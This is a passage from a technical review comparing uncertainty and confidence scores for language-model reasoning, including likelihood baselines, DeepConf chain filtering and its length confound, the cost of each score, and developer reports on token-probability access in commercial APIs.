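The experiments seem to use a different likelihood score from the theory. On AIME, the likelihood baseline was right 6% of the time and had a calibration error of 89 percentage points, so its average confidence must have been about 95%. A whole solution to a competition problem would almost never have such a high probability, so the baseline probably used the average per token, as perplexity does. If the combined method did too, nearly every chain would add about the same amount and the total would be close to a vote count, which could explain why the gains were small.

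Zhou, Tan and colleagues didn't report coverage at an error limit. The closest evidence is the average calibration error, which fell from 13.4 percentage points with voting to 12.4 with the combined method. The improvement is small, and better calibration doesn't necessarily mean a better ranking.

### Filtering chains before they vote

A system can also use likelihood to decide which reasoning chains count in a vote. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called DeepConf. DeepConf measures token confidence as the average negative log-probability of the most likely candidates for the next token. This number is high when one token has most of the probability, because the other candidates then have tiny probabilities. Unlike perplexity, it does not depend on which token the model picks.

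DeepConf averages token confidence over only part of a chain. One version uses the last 2,048 tokens and another the least confident stretches. The system then keeps the most confident 10% or 90% of the chains and weights each vote by confidence. The table compares an ordinary vote among 512 chains with a vote among the 10% that had the most confident endings:

| Model and mathematics contest | Ordinary vote | Filtered vote |
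|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Filtering raised accuracy in 11 of 14 combinations of model and dataset and lowered it in the other three, with an average gain of 2.3 percentage points. The datasets are contests with only 30 problems each, so one problem changes accuracy by 3.3 points.

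DeepConf can also reduce computation by stopping a chain as soon as its confidence over a 2,048-token window falls below a threshold. It sets this threshold for each problem using 16 complete chains. It stops sampling altogether when one answer has a large enough share of the weighted vote. Together, these rules cut generated tokens by up to 84.7%. The weighted vote share combines likelihood and agreement, and a developer could calibrate it as a refusal score. DeepConf uses it only to decide when to stop sampling, and always gives an answer.

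Later studies found smaller benefits. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that DeepConf-style filters barely changed the results of a majority vote with 128 reasoning chains per question. The results changed more only when the filters kept just 10% of the chains, which left few votes to count.

Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, argues that DeepConf's score mostly measures how long a chain is. A small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote 16 chains for each of 500 mathematics problems. Mallappa then measured how well different scores separated right from wrong chains for the same problem:

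| Score | AUROC, MATH500 | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf's lowest window average | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length alone, shorter is better | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf's score after removing the effect of length | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Token confidence drifts slowly, so a longer chain has more chances to pass through a low stretch, and its lowest window average tends to be lower. When Mallappa checked this within single chains on MATH500, the lowest average fell by 0.74 as a chain grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. It fell by only 0.15 when Mallappa shuffled the tokens' confidence values, which removes slow drifts.

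Filtering did not consistently improve the vote in this experiment, but MATH500 left little room for improvement. The ordinary vote was right on 92.0% of the problems, and at least one of the 16 chains was right on 92.5%, so even a perfect filter could have added only half a percentage point. GSM8K left more room, since the corresponding figures were 91.0% and 98.0%, and filtered votes there ranged from 87.7% to 93.3%. The results could differ for a larger model on harder problems, and Fu and colleagues used 32 times as many chains.

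These AUROCs also come from comparing chains for the same problem, while a refusal filter has to compare chains for different problems. Length could be a useful refusal score if models write longer chains for problems they get wrong. A developer who wants to use token confidence should therefore check that it beats length, which is trivial to measure and does not require access to token probabilities.

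### What the scores cost

Perplexity and the summed log-likelihood cost almost nothing when the interface returns token probabilities, as *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) notes for the summed score. The alternatives need more computation, more access or both:

| Score | Additional model calls | Runs code | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity or summed log-likelihood | None | No | Probabilities of the chosen tokens |
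| Top-5 entropy | None | No | Probabilities over the whole vocabulary |
| Self-verification | One short call | No | Probabilities of "True" and "False" |
| Probe | None | No | Internal activations and labelled answers |
| Share of the model's own tests passed | One call to write the tests | Yes | Text only |
| Agreement between ten programs' text | Up to ten samples | No | Text only |
| Cluster ratio, as tested by Zhou, Li and colleagues | 64 programs and 64 tests | Yes | Text only |

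*Code Is More Than Text* gives the time per HumanEval problem for Qwen3-14B on one A100 graphics card. Top-5 entropy took 2.29 seconds, including writing the program, and the model's own tests took 3.06 seconds. Comparing ten programs took 7.10 seconds, just over three times as long as top-5 entropy for the same average AUROC. The test method took 502 seconds for all 164 problems. Running the tests took only about two of those seconds, and writing the programs and tests took nearly all the rest. Running generated code also requires a secure, isolated environment, which these times do not reflect.

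For short factual answers, two alternatives that require relatively little computation worked better than average log-probability. Zhang and colleagues compared four scores in nine combinations of model and dataset, after training the models for accuracy. Average log-probability had a lower AUROC than self-verification, semantic entropy and a probe in all nine. Self-verification requires one more call to the model. A probe must be fitted once on labelled answers, but requires very little computation afterwards. The probe was the most consistent of the four, although semantic entropy was better in some cases.

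### Access to token probabilities

Many developers cannot compute perplexity because the commercial interface they use does not return token probabilities. With open-weight models, they can compute any of these scores. With commercial models, access to token probabilities depends on the model and its settings, and users have described this access as confusing over the past year.

In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer had to stop requesting token probabilities after switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. Another user replied that OpenAI had not offered them for any reasoning model since o1-preview. Two later models did return them to users who had switched reasoning off. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another thread on the forum, a user received them from GPT-5.1 but got an empty list after asking for the answer in a fixed data format. In *GPT 5.2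 LogProbs support removed?*, a user received probabilities for up to 20 candidates per token from GPT-5.4, but the same request to GPT-5.4 mini failed.

Google's interface for OpenAI-style requests also lacked token probabilities, according to a reply in the Google forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*. Jiri_Podivin had got an error when requesting them from Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the reply was that the interface did not support them yet. They may still have been available through Google's native interface.

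These reports come from users, not official documentation, and cover OpenAI models only up to GPT-5.4. Developers using a newer model have to test their exact combination of model, settings and output format. Even when token probabilities are available, a list of 20 candidates only approximates top-5 entropy, because the full calculation uses the whole vocabulary.

Having to switch off reasoning can also cancel out the filter's benefit. If the model makes more errors without reasoning, the filter has to refuse more tasks to meet the same limit, whichever score it uses. A consistency score needs only the text of the answers, so the developer can leave reasoning on and pay for additional samples instead.
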